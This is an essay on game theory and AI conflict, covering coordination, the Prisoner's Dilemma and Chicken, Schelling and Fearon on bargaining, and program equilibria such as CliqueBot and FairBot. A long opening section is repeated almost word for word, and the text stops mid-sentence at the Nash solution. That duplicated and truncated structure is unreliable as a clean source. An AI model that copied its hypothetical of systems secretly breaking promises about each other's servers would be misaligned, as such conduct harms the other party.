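# Why solving collective action problems does not solve bargaining problems among AI systems

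## Two kinds of cooperation problem

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944, and economists and political scientists have since applied it to wage talks, tariffs, arms control and war. Some researchers now use it to study how advanced AI systems might deal with one another, and whether they could end up in a damaging conflict.

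In a collective action problem, the parties agree on a better outcome, but individual incentives or mistrust keep them from reaching it. In a bargaining problem, the parties prefer different outcomes among several that are efficient, meaning that no change could help one party without hurting another. AI systems that can verify each other's commitments have a known way to solve the standard collective action problems, but it does not determine who should get the larger share of a deal they both want.

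### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two AI systems built by different developers have to divide 100 units of some resource, such as computing capacity. If they agree on a split, each gets its share. If they fight, they destroy the resource and both get nothing.

A payoff is a number measuring how good an outcome is for a party, by that party's own standards. Payoffs here are given in units. The disagreement outcome is what each party gets if they don't reach an agreement. In this example it is zero for both, but in other cases it might be milder, such as each party keeping what it had before.

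An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. A split of 40 and 40, with 20 units left idle, is not Pareto-optimal, because 50 and 50 would be better for both. Splits of 50 and 50, 80 and 20, and 100 and 0 are all Pareto-optimal, since an outcome does not have to be fair to qualify. The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes. In whole units it has 101 points, one for each way of dividing the entire resource.

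A party's demand is the least it will settle for. If two systems are dividing 100 units, demands of 50 and 40 are compatible, but demands of 60 and 50 are not because they add up to 110. A bargaining failure occurs when incompatible demands leave both systems with nothing, even though many splits would have been better for both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could improve its payoff by changing only its own strategy. A credible commitment is a restriction that a party places on its own later choices and that the other side has good reason to believe.

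### Three games

The table below shows three small games. The rows are the first system's options and the columns are the second system's. Each cell lists the first system's payoff first.

| Pure coordination | Format A | Format B | Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Chicken | Demand 20 | Demand 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Format A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | **Demand 20** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
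| **Format B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | **Demand 80** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

In a pure coordination problem, two AI systems might have to choose a shared message format before they can exchange data. Both want to match, and neither cares which format they use. If they choose without communicating, they may pick different formats. One message announcing a choice prevents this, and neither system has a reason to lie in that message or go back on it.

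The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder. Suppose both systems have promised to leave each other's servers alone during the talks, and each could secretly break its promise. If the other system keeps its promise, a system gets 5 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If the other system breaks its promise, a system gets 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. Defection is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Both systems end up with 1 when they could each have had 3.

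Unenforced promises do not help in this game. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls them "cheap talk", because a player who believes the other's promise has even more reason to defect. Taking turns does not help either, because whoever moves second gains by defecting, and whoever moves first can foresee this. Still, both systems prefer 3 each to 1 each, and both would sign an enforceable contract to get it.

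Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In the version above, each system demands either 20 or 80 of the 100 units, and the systems split any remainder equally. If both demand 20, each therefore gets 50, and if both demand 80, they fight.

Both systems want to avoid the fight, but they agree on little else. The best reply to a demand of 80 is to accept 20, since the alternative is getting nothing, and the best reply to a demand of 20 is to demand 80. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which each system picks one option for certain, and each system prefers the equilibrium where it gets 80. The even split is also Pareto-optimal, but it is not an equilibrium, because either system could gain by raising its demand if the other kept its own unchanged.

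The contract "I will aim for the outcome we agree on if you do" would solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't help in Chicken because the systems have not agreed on an outcome.

### From trade talks to AI

The economist Thomas Schelling drew a related distinction in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which later became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He set aside the "efficiency" side of bargaining, the search for adjustments that profit everyone, to study the "distributional" side, where more for one party means less for the other. His main idea was that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller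 can see this, and can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled getting the idea in graduate school, from reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book rather than the book itself, and then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

The 1956 essay also contains two small games that match the Prisoner's Dilemma and the bargaining problem quite closely. In the first, the players need enforceable promises. In the second, whoever commits first wins, and if both commit by mistake, they lock themselves into a stalemate. Schelling uses "promise" to mean a commitment *to* the other party that lets both reach something they want, whereas the buyer's bet is a commitment *against* the seller and works only if the seller cannot release him from it. The ability to bind oneself therefore helps people solve the first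 problem, but in the second they can use it against each other.

Political scientists took up the distinction in the 1980s, when they asked why states cooperate without a world government. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) reviews their debate. Arthur Stein, for example, had classed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and the International Coffee Agreement as Prisoner's Dilemmas, and radio and air-traffic conventions as coordination problems. Stephen Krasner, in his 1991 article on global communications, "Life on the Pareto Frontier", argued that coordination problems with winners and losers were the more common kind. Fearon points out that Krasner grouped Chicken with the Prisoner's Dilemma, although most game theorists would see Chicken as a conflict over which equilibrium to pick.

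Fearon thought that almost any treaty involves both kinds of problem, so cases should not be sorted into one or the other. A treaty can almost always take many forms, and states will rank them differently, so they must first bargain over which one to adopt and then enforce it. He also warned that two-by-two tables greatly oversimplify bargaining, which in practice runs through offers and counteroffers and usually involves bluffing about one's bottom line.

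To see how bargaining and enforcement affect each other, Fearon built a model in which two states hold out over two possible deals and then police the chosen deal through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let $x$ be the first state's share under the deal it prefers and $y$ its share under the other deal. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be what each state loses per unit of time without an agreement, and let $r$ be the rate at which both discount the future. If the states do not settle at once, the expected wait is

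$$T = \frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}$$

Suppose the two possible deals are a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, with costs of 0.1 for each side. The wait is then $0.2/r$, which is two years if the states discount at 10% a year and ten years if they discount at 2%. When states care more about the future, an agreement is easier to enforce because the threat of losing later cooperation matters more to them, but they also have more reason to wait for the better deal. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the model allows only two deals and also has equilibria in which one side gives in immediately.

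## Two kinds of cooperation problem

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first set it out in general form in 1944, and economists and political scientists have since applied it to wage talks, tariffs, arms control and war. Some researchers now use it to study how advanced AI systems might deal with one another and whether they could end up in a damaging conflict.

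In a collective action problem, the parties agree that some outcome would be better, but individual incentives or mistrust keep them from reaching it. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are efficient, meaning that no change could help one party without hurting another, and the parties prefer different ones. AI systems that can verify each other's commitments can solve the standard collective action problems by a known method, but that method does not determine who should get the larger share of a deal they both want.

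### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two AI systems built by different developers have to divide 100 units of a resource, such as computing capacity. If they agree on a split, each gets its share, but if they fight, they destroy the resource and both get nothing.

A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a party, by that party's own standards. Payoffs here are measured in units. The disagreement outcome is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. In this example it is zero for both, but in other cases it might be milder, such as each party keeping what it had before.

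An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. A split of 40 and 40, with 20 units left idle, is not Pareto-optimal, because 50 and 50 would be better for both. Splits of 50 and 50, 80 and 20, and 100 and 0 are all Pareto-optimal, because fairness is not part of the definition. The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes. In whole units, it has 101 points, one for each way of dividing all 100 units.

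A party's demand is the least it will settle for. If two systems are dividing a total of 100, demands of 50 and 40 are compatible, but demands of 60 and 50 are not, because they add up to 110. A bargaining failure occurs when incompatible demands leave both systems with nothing, even though many splits would have been better for both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could improve its payoff by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. A credible commitment is a restriction that a party places on its own later choices and that the other side has good reason to believe will hold.

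### Three games

The table below shows three small games. The rows are the first system's options, and the columns are the second system's. Each cell lists the first system's payoff first.

| Pure coordination | Format A | Format B | Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Chicken | Demand 20 | Demand 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Format A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | **Demand 20** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
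| **Format B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | **Demand 80** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

In a pure coordination problem, two systems might have to pick a message format. Both want to use the same one, and any format they share would suit them equally well. They may still pick different formats if they choose without communicating, but one message announcing a choice prevents this, and neither system has any reason to lie about its choice or go back on it.

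The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder. Suppose both systems have promised to leave each other's servers alone during the talks, but each could secretly break its promise. If the other system keeps its promise, a system gets 5 by defecting (breaking its own promise) and 3 by cooperating. If the other system defects, a system gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and both systems get 1 when they could have had 3.

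Talking does not help here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that game theorists call an unenforced promise in this game "cheap talk" because a player who believes the promise can gain by defecting. Taking turns does not help either, because whoever moves second gains by defecting, and whoever moves first can foresee this. But the two systems agree that 3 and 3 is better than 1 and 1, and both would sign a contract to get 3 each if someone could enforce it.

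Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In the version above, each system demands either 20 or 80 of the 100 units, and the systems split anything left over equally. They get 50 each if both demand 20, and they fight if both demand 80.

Both systems want to avoid the fight. If one demands 80, the other does best to settle for 20, since 20 is better than nothing, but if one settles for 20, the other does best to demand 80. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which neither system randomizes, and each system prefers a different one. The even split is also Pareto-optimal, but it is not an equilibrium, because either system could gain by raising its demand if the other did not change its own.

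The contract "I will aim for the outcome we agree on if you do" would solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does not help in Chicken, where the systems have not agreed on an outcome for it to specify.

### From house prices to treaties

The economist Thomas Schelling drew a related distinction in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He set aside the "efficiency" side of bargaining, the search for adjustments that profit everyone, to study the "distributional" side, where more for one party means less for the other. His main idea was that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to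 him. The seller can see this, and must either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, which he had not read, and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

The 1956 essay also contains two small games that correspond to the two problems. In the one that resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players need enforceable promises. A promise, as Schelling uses the word, is a commitment *to* the other party, and it lets both get something they want. In the bargaining game, whoever commits first wins, and if both commit by mistake, they end in stalemate. The buyer's bet is a commitment of this kind, made *against* the other party, and it works only if the seller cannot get him released from it. The ability to bind oneself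 therefore helps both players in the first game but can be used against the other player in the second.

Political scientists took up the distinction in the 1980s, when they asked how states cooperate without a world government. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) reviews their debate. Arthur Stein classed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and the International Coffee Agreement as Prisoner's Dilemmas, and radio and air-traffic conventions as coordination problems. Stephen Krasner, writing on global communications in 1991, argued that coordination problems were more common, including those in which each side favours a different way of coordinating. Fearon points out that Krasner grouped Chicken with the Prisoner's Dilemma, although most game theorists would call it a coordination problem with conflicting interests.

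Fearon thought it was a mistake to ask which kind is more common. Almost any treaty can take many forms, and states will rank those forms differently, so they must first bargain over which treaty to have and then enforce it. He also warned that two-by-two tables are very simplified models of bargaining, which in practice involves offers and counteroffers and, usually, uncertainty about the least the other side will accept.

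To see how bargaining and enforcement affect each other, Fearon built a model in which two states hold out over two possible deals and then police the chosen deal through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let $x$ be the first state's share under the deal it prefers and $y$ its share under the other deal. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be what each state loses per unit of time without an agreement, and let $r$ be the rate at which both discount the future. If the states do not settle at once, the expected wait is

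$$T = \frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}$$

If the two possible deals are a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, and each side has costs of 0.1, the wait is $0.2/r$, where $r$ is the annual discount rate. That is two years if the states discount at 10% a year and ten years if they discount at 2%. Agreements are easier to enforce when states care more about the future, because the threat of losing later cooperation matters more to them. But caring more about the future also makes them more willing to wait for the better deal. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the model allows only two deals and also has equilibria in which one side gives in immediately.

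The model's implications for monitoring are probably more useful for thinking about AI. If the states could enforce neither deal, they would have no reason to bargain seriously, and if they could enforce only one, they would have nothing to bargain over. They have a reason to hold out for a better deal only when both are enforceable. Better monitoring makes more deals enforceable, so it can create a bargaining problem where previously there was only mistrust, even though monitoring does not appear in the formula for the wait.

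### The claim about AI systems

Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, applies the distinction to AI. His standard example is the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people would rather attend either concert together than go alone, but each prefers a different composer. He argues that neither alignment (getting a system to do what its developers want) nor superhuman bargaining skill removes the difficulty of settling on one option. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to it. Torges worries most about systems that developers build independently, because they may apply different rules for what counts as an acceptable deal.

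He allows that a credible commitment can prevent conflict when one party clearly moves first. If one system visibly binds itself to demanding 80 units, the other does best to accept 20, so the split is uneven but there is no fight. Close races between developers look more like simultaneous play, where each side commits before seeing the other's choice.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (30 August 2023), DiGiovanni writes that solutions to collective action problems "don't necessarily solve bargaining problems" among artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. He describes collective action problems as "posed by nature". The AGIs already agree on the outcome they want, and greater capability helps them develop the means to achieve it. Bargaining problems are "posed by other AGIs", and there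 is no obvious guarantee that greater capability will solve them, because the other side may become more capable too.

The boundary is not entirely sharp, as DiGiovanni concedes in a footnote, because a Prisoner's Dilemma can itself contain a bargaining problem if the players can randomise together. In the table above, a shared coin toss between 3, 3 and 5, 0 gives the systems 4 and 1.5 on average. Both prefer that to mutual defection, but only the first system prefers it to plain cooperation, so they could still bargain over which of the two to choose.

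DiGiovanni was answering a view he had encountered in private conversation and on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk and decision theory. His main written example is a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder. On DiGiovanni's reading, Yudkowsky argued in part that because the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma turned out to have a solution, we should suspect that bargaining problems have one too. The bargaining problem under discussion was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. DiGiovanni also disagrees with Udell, another writer on the forum, about whether agents can avoid commitment races by committing to their own notion of a fair split. In a commitment race, each agent tries to bind itself before the other's commitment can influence it. He credits Wentworth and Demski, two other writers,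 with having already recognized the distinction.

Overall, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. But he thinks the particular arguments he had heard for this are weak and overconfident, and that they lead people to undervalue technical work on the problem. The post's "don't necessarily" is a modest claim, and one plausible way for capable systems to get stuck is enough to support it.

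### Why software may bind itself better than people can

All this would matter less if AI systems were as bad at making commitments as people are. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. Instead, union officials stir up their members until the officials can no longer accept a lower wage, and governments negotiate under laws that the legislature will not meet in time to change. The other side can rarely be sure how binding these commitments are.

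A computer program can be much more explicit. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that AGIs will make credible conditional commitments by reading each other's source code. He cites a classic program by McAfee that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Anyone who reads that code can see what it will do without having to trust anybody's character. Researchers study such arrangements under the name "program equilibrium."

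An AI system might also hand the negotiation to a successor with fixed instructions that both sides can audit. Schelling described the human version, a bargaining agent whose instructions are visible to the opponent and hard or impossible to change. A human agent can still misunderstand the instructions, take a bribe or find a way to contact the person they represent. Software could in principle prevent more of these failures.

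Relying on code inspection may be difficult in practice. Torges notes that in current machine learning a system's decision rules may exist only implicitly in what it has learned, so a large neural network is much harder to inspect than McAfee's few lines of code. Each side also has to know that the code it inspected is the code that will run.

But suppose engineers overcome all of this. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. If people there bargain face to face, the first firm offer wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. Two AI systems that can commit perfectly could fail to divide their 100 units in the same way. If each commits to demanding 80 before seeing the other's demand, neither can back down and both get nothing.

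## How conditional commitments solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, and what they leave open

A conditional commitment binds a party to an action that depends on what the other party has committed to. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that ordinary contracts work this way, because each signatory promises to honour the contract if the other does. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price has made a conditional commitment too.

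In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, each developer gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now suppose each developer writes a program to make the choice, and each program receives the other's source code as input.

### A program that checks for its own copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from an old observation of von Neumann's, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He analysed McAfee's program from the previous section, which Howard had also described in the 1980s:

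```
if the other program equals this program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Later writers call this program CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. If both developers submit it, both programs cooperate and each system gets 3. If the second developer submits any other program, the first program defects, so the second system gets 1 if its program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Switching therefore lowers its system's payoff by at least 2, and the same is true for the first developer. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each party submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Two copies of CliqueBot form one, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the original game.

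*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If the other program always defects, nothing beats defecting against it. But a developer loses little by trying CliqueBot. CliqueBot gets 5 from a program that always cooperates and 1 from a program that always defects, the same as an unconditional defector, and it gets 3 instead of 1 from another CliqueBot. It would do worse against a program that rewards only unconditional defectors, but it is hard to see why anyone would write one.

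In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that a causal decision theorist can cooperate in this way. Some writers have suggested that such cooperation requires an unusual decision theory, in which an agent's choice can count as settling what a similar agent chooses even without any causal link between them. A causal decision theorist picks the option with the best effects. If the only options are "cooperate" and "defect", that means defecting. But if the options include programs, the choice of program affects what the other side does, because the other side's program reads the chosen program's text and acts on it. A causal decision theorist can therefore submit CliqueBot because of its effect on the other program.

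### Making the match less brittle

Exact matching is a poor test in practice because two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one has an extra blank line. They will also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, an example from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A developer could add a list of approved programs, but the list could include only programs the developer already knew about.

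Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It is not obvious what two FairBots do, since each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, determines the outcome. It applies to formal systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

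Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Write $\Box A$ for "there is a proof of $A$". If there is a proof of $A$, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so $\Box A \to B$. For the same reason, $\Box B \to A$. Together these give

$$\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$$

and the formal system can prove all this from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem it can then prove $A \wedge B$. Both programs find the proof and both cooperate. The argument never assumes that the two texts are identical, so the FairBots can be in different programming languages. A defector still gains nothing, because a sound formal system contains no proof that it will cooperate.

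The original FairBot searches through proofs without limit, which no real computer could do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version that stops after checking every proof of up to $k$ characters. Two of these programs still cooperate with each other if $k$ is large enough. But the limit can change the outcome for a related program, which cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that the other will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short.

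A harder problem is that it may not be possible to prove much about AI systems. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give large neural networks as an example, and prefer to have each program run the other to see what it does. If both programs simply do this, they loop forever, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the loop with a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the simulated copies eventually cooperates without running its opponent, and every program above it in the chain copies that choice. If $\epsilon$ is 5%, this takes 20 runs on average. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 one time in twenty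 and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.2, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

Developers do not have to choose the same repair. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that Oesterheld's simulation-based program and three proof-based ones all cooperate with one another, given suitable settings, though none of them cooperates with CliqueBot. Their compatibility helps systems whose developers have never met. But the programs can differ this much and still work together because they all aim at the same outcome, mutual cooperation. The choice of that outcome looks obvious in a game whose two actions are called "cooperate" and "defect".

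Results in practice are more mixed. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which analysing other programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models may be better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents submitted Python programs that read each other, and the agents converged to approximate program equilibria. Access to the code is another obstacle. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, because outsiders can often query a deployed model but not see its weights. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. Better inspection tools should therefore help here, and developers at least know what they would need to build.

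### The folk theorem

The same trick supports many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. To describe them, Tennenholtz uses each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. It is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a system facing a defector can still defect. It is 20 in the game of Chicken from the previous section, because a system facing a demand of 80 can still accept 20.

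Tennenholtz proved that players can reach a set of payoffs in some program equilibrium if and only if some combination of strategies, possibly randomised, produces those payoffs and each player gets at least its minimax payoff. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

The proof uses a longer version of CliqueBot. For any combination of strategies that meets the two conditions, we can write a program that lists each player's part in it, along with the punishment strategy that holds each player to its minimax payoff. The program compares the submitted texts. If they match, it plays its own player's part. If another player's text differs, it plays the punishment strategy for that player. That player then gets at most its minimax payoff, so it gains nothing by deviating.

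In Chicken, one such program demands 20 if the other program equals itself and 80 otherwise. Two copies of it get 50 each. A developer who switches to another program faces a demand of 80 and gets at most 20. Conditional commitments therefore make the even split an equilibrium, which it was not when the systems chose their demands directly. But two copies of a program that assigns 80 to the first system and 20 to the second also form an equilibrium, as do two copies of one that assigns 20 to the first and 80 to the second. The developers can enforce any of the three splits, but they still have to decide which.

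The method of checking affects which outcomes the programs can enforce. Cooper and colleagues show that simulation-based programs can enforce every feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than its minimax payoff, provided all the programs can read the same sequence of random numbers. Without that shared sequence, they cannot enforce every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. But a wider range of enforceable outcomes only gives the players more to choose among. Fearon observes in a footnote that the folk theorems for repeated games similarly imply that practically every endlessly repeated game of mixed motives is a bargaining problem, at least in the basic sense that the players have several enforceable outcomes and rank them differently.

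### An unequal deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma

This difficulty arises even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it seems obvious which outcome counts as cooperation. For example, both systems could submit a program that compares its own text with the other program's. If the texts match, the first system cooperates with probability one half and the second always cooperates. If they differ, the program defects.

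When both developers submit this program, the first system gets 4 on average and the second gets 1.5, as with the shared coin toss in the previous section. The second developer may well resent this, but any other program would leave its system with at most 1. The first developer would also lose by switching, even to a program that defects every time, because the second program defects if the first is different. The arrangement is therefore a program equilibrium. It doesn't require a shared coin because only the first system randomises, which it can do inside its own program.

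The deal is also Pareto-optimal. If the first system cooperates with probability $p$ and the second always cooperates, their average payoffs are

$$(5-2p,\; 3p)$$

Raising $p$ helps the second system and hurts the first, and no other combination of actions does better for both. The second system gets more than its minimax payoff of 1 whenever $p$ is above one third, so the first could push for a payoff of almost 4.33 and leave the second with barely more than 1. With the roles swapped, the second system could do the same. The outcome in which each system gets 3 is one point on this frontier.

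Because the two systems have the same options and payoffs, most people would regard the equal outcome, 3 and 3, as the natural choice. It also has the highest total, 6 rather than 5.5, but each number measures how good an outcome is by one party's own standards. Adding them requires a way to compare the two parties, and a developer who stands to get 4 need not accept the comparison. Real systems will rarely have such symmetric options. They could adopt a rule for choosing a fair outcome, but they might then disagree about the rule.

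Suppose the first developer submits a program that accepts only the deal worth 4 to its own system and 1.5 to the other, while the second submits one that accepts only the reverse. Each program reads the other's code, determines that the other will not accept its deal, and defects, so both systems get 1. Replacing exact matching with proofs or simulation makes no difference, because each program already predicts the other correctly.

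The developers might instead write more flexible programs. Call a program "Insist" if it accepts only the unequal deal that favours its own system, and "Accept" if it goes along with that deal when it meets Insist, and settles for 3 and 3 when it meets another Accept. The choice of program then gives these payoffs:

| | Accept | Insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4 |
| **Insist** | 4, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

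This is Chicken again, with Insist in place of the demand for 80. A developer could also submit a program that accepts only 3 and 3, and the other side's best response would be to cooperate. But if that program meets Insist, both programs defect. Each developer therefore has a reason to lock in its demand before the other chooses. Developers might also give their programs instructions for renegotiating after a clash, but the folk theorem doesn't require this.

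### Problems posed by nature and by other agents

DiGiovanni's contrast between problems "posed by nature" and problems "posed by other AGIs" fits the two halves of this example reasonably well. Brittle matching and unreadable neural networks are obstacles to something both developers want, so if one invents a better way to verify programs, the other has good reason to adopt it. A clash between two Insist programs is different, because a better verification tool may make each side more confident that the other can see its demand and will give way.

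The phrase is slightly misleading, however, because the other system, rather than nature, might break a promise about servers, and there would be no Prisoner's Dilemma if that system had no incentive to defect. It is more useful to distinguish the problems by whether the parties agree on the outcome they are trying to secure, though the two kinds of difficulty often occur together.

Tennenholtz illustrates the Prisoner's Dilemma with a small public good, in which two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space for public use. Both would rather share than have nobody share, but each would most like to keep its own disk private while using the other's. CliqueBot solves the problem when these are the only two options, but programmers can also choose how much disk space to share. Suppose a shared pool would cost 100 in total and be worth 80 to each programmer. Neither would build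 it alone, but both gain from any division of the cost in which each pays less than 80. The commitment "I will pay my share if you pay yours" prevents free-riding but doesn't determine what the shares are. If each programmer commits to paying 40 and no more, they are 20 short and the pool is not built.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) has a cleaner example, set in a variant of the board game Diplomacy that researchers use to test language models. In one small version, all players can disband their armies and punish anyone who breaks the peace. Two of the players border the same neutral province, which only one of them can have. Giving it to either one produces a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and each prefers the equilibrium in which it gets the province. The two can therefore agree fully on disarmament and still fail to agree on who gets the province.

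Fearon collects evidence that governments often get stuck on this second kind of question. Michael Webb found that talks on coordinating economic policy were mainly about how to distribute the burden of adjustment, not about fear of cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little sign that fear of reneging hampered the 1978 Bonn summit. In the last three rounds of world trade talks before Fearon's article, governments stalled over who would make concessions. This evidence does not show that enforcement is easy, because governments may never negotiate treaties they could not enforce, and those treaties would not appear in the studies.

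### Why a longer future cuts both ways

Political scientists had argued that states would cooperate more easily if they expected to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon's model supports this for enforcement but not for bargaining, as the previous section explained. A second formula shows how much patience helps with enforcement.

Suppose a deal gives a state a share $s$ of a yearly benefit worth 1. By cheating, the state can get $a$ per year until the other notices, which takes time $\Delta$. Cooperation then collapses for good, and the state loses $c$ per year. If it discounts the future at rate $r$, it will keep the deal as long as

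$$r\Delta \le \ln\frac{a+c}{a-s}$$

In the earlier example, the states split the good 60–40 and had costs of 0.1. If cheating is worth 1.5 per year, the state with 40% is more tempted to cheat. When both states discount at 10% a year, that state keeps the deal if the other would detect cheating within about 3.7 years. When they discount at 2%, it keeps the deal even if detection would take almost 19 years. The same drop in the discount rate lengthened the expected wait from two years to ten.

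The wait grows as the discount rate $r$ falls because more is at stake. If the better deal is worth $x-y$ more per year, that advantage is worth $(x-y)/r$ in total today, which rises as $r$ falls. A patient state also loses less by conceding next year instead of this year. In Fearon's equilibrium, neither side knows when the other will give in, and both hold out longer on average, until the losses from waiting again balance the chance of winning. If the benefits of cooperation will soon expire, as when central banks want to rescue a currency, the parties have less to gain by holding out and should agree faster.

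Fearon points out that if a state could detect and answer cheating instantly, reneging would bring no short-run gain and there would be no enforcement problem. AI systems that could read each other's programs before acting would come close to this, because $\Delta$ in the formula would be effectively zero. In the model, every deal that both sides prefer to no agreement would then be enforceable, including the lopsided ones that slow monitoring would have ruled out. Patient systems would therefore have more to gain by holding out for a better deal.

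How long they would hold out is much less certain. If having no agreement costs each side 5 per year and the discount rate is 10%, even Fearon's least efficient equilibrium produces a deal within a year about 63% of the time. He also admits that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when the parties can propose any split they like. The standard models predict immediate agreement if the parties know each other's costs. Otherwise, a longer future may speed up or delay agreement, depending on the model and the equilibrium. Two AI systems could presumably exchange thousands of offers in the time a government takes to approve one, so the years of delay in the two-deal model probably would not carry over to them. But quick offers help little if each developer has already submitted a program that accepts only one deal.

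## When fairness standards disagree

Two programs that each insist on a different deal will clash. Their developers could avoid this by writing programs that accept any fair deal and refuse the rest. If the developers mean the same thing by "fair", the programs will agree. But economists have proposed several exact definitions of a fair deal, and these often lead to different outcomes.

### Four bargaining solutions

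A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome from the Pareto frontier. Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the parties' payoffs from a deal, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ for what they get if talks fail, so that $u_1-d_1$ is the first party's gain from the deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950, in *The Bargaining Problem*. The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of gains:

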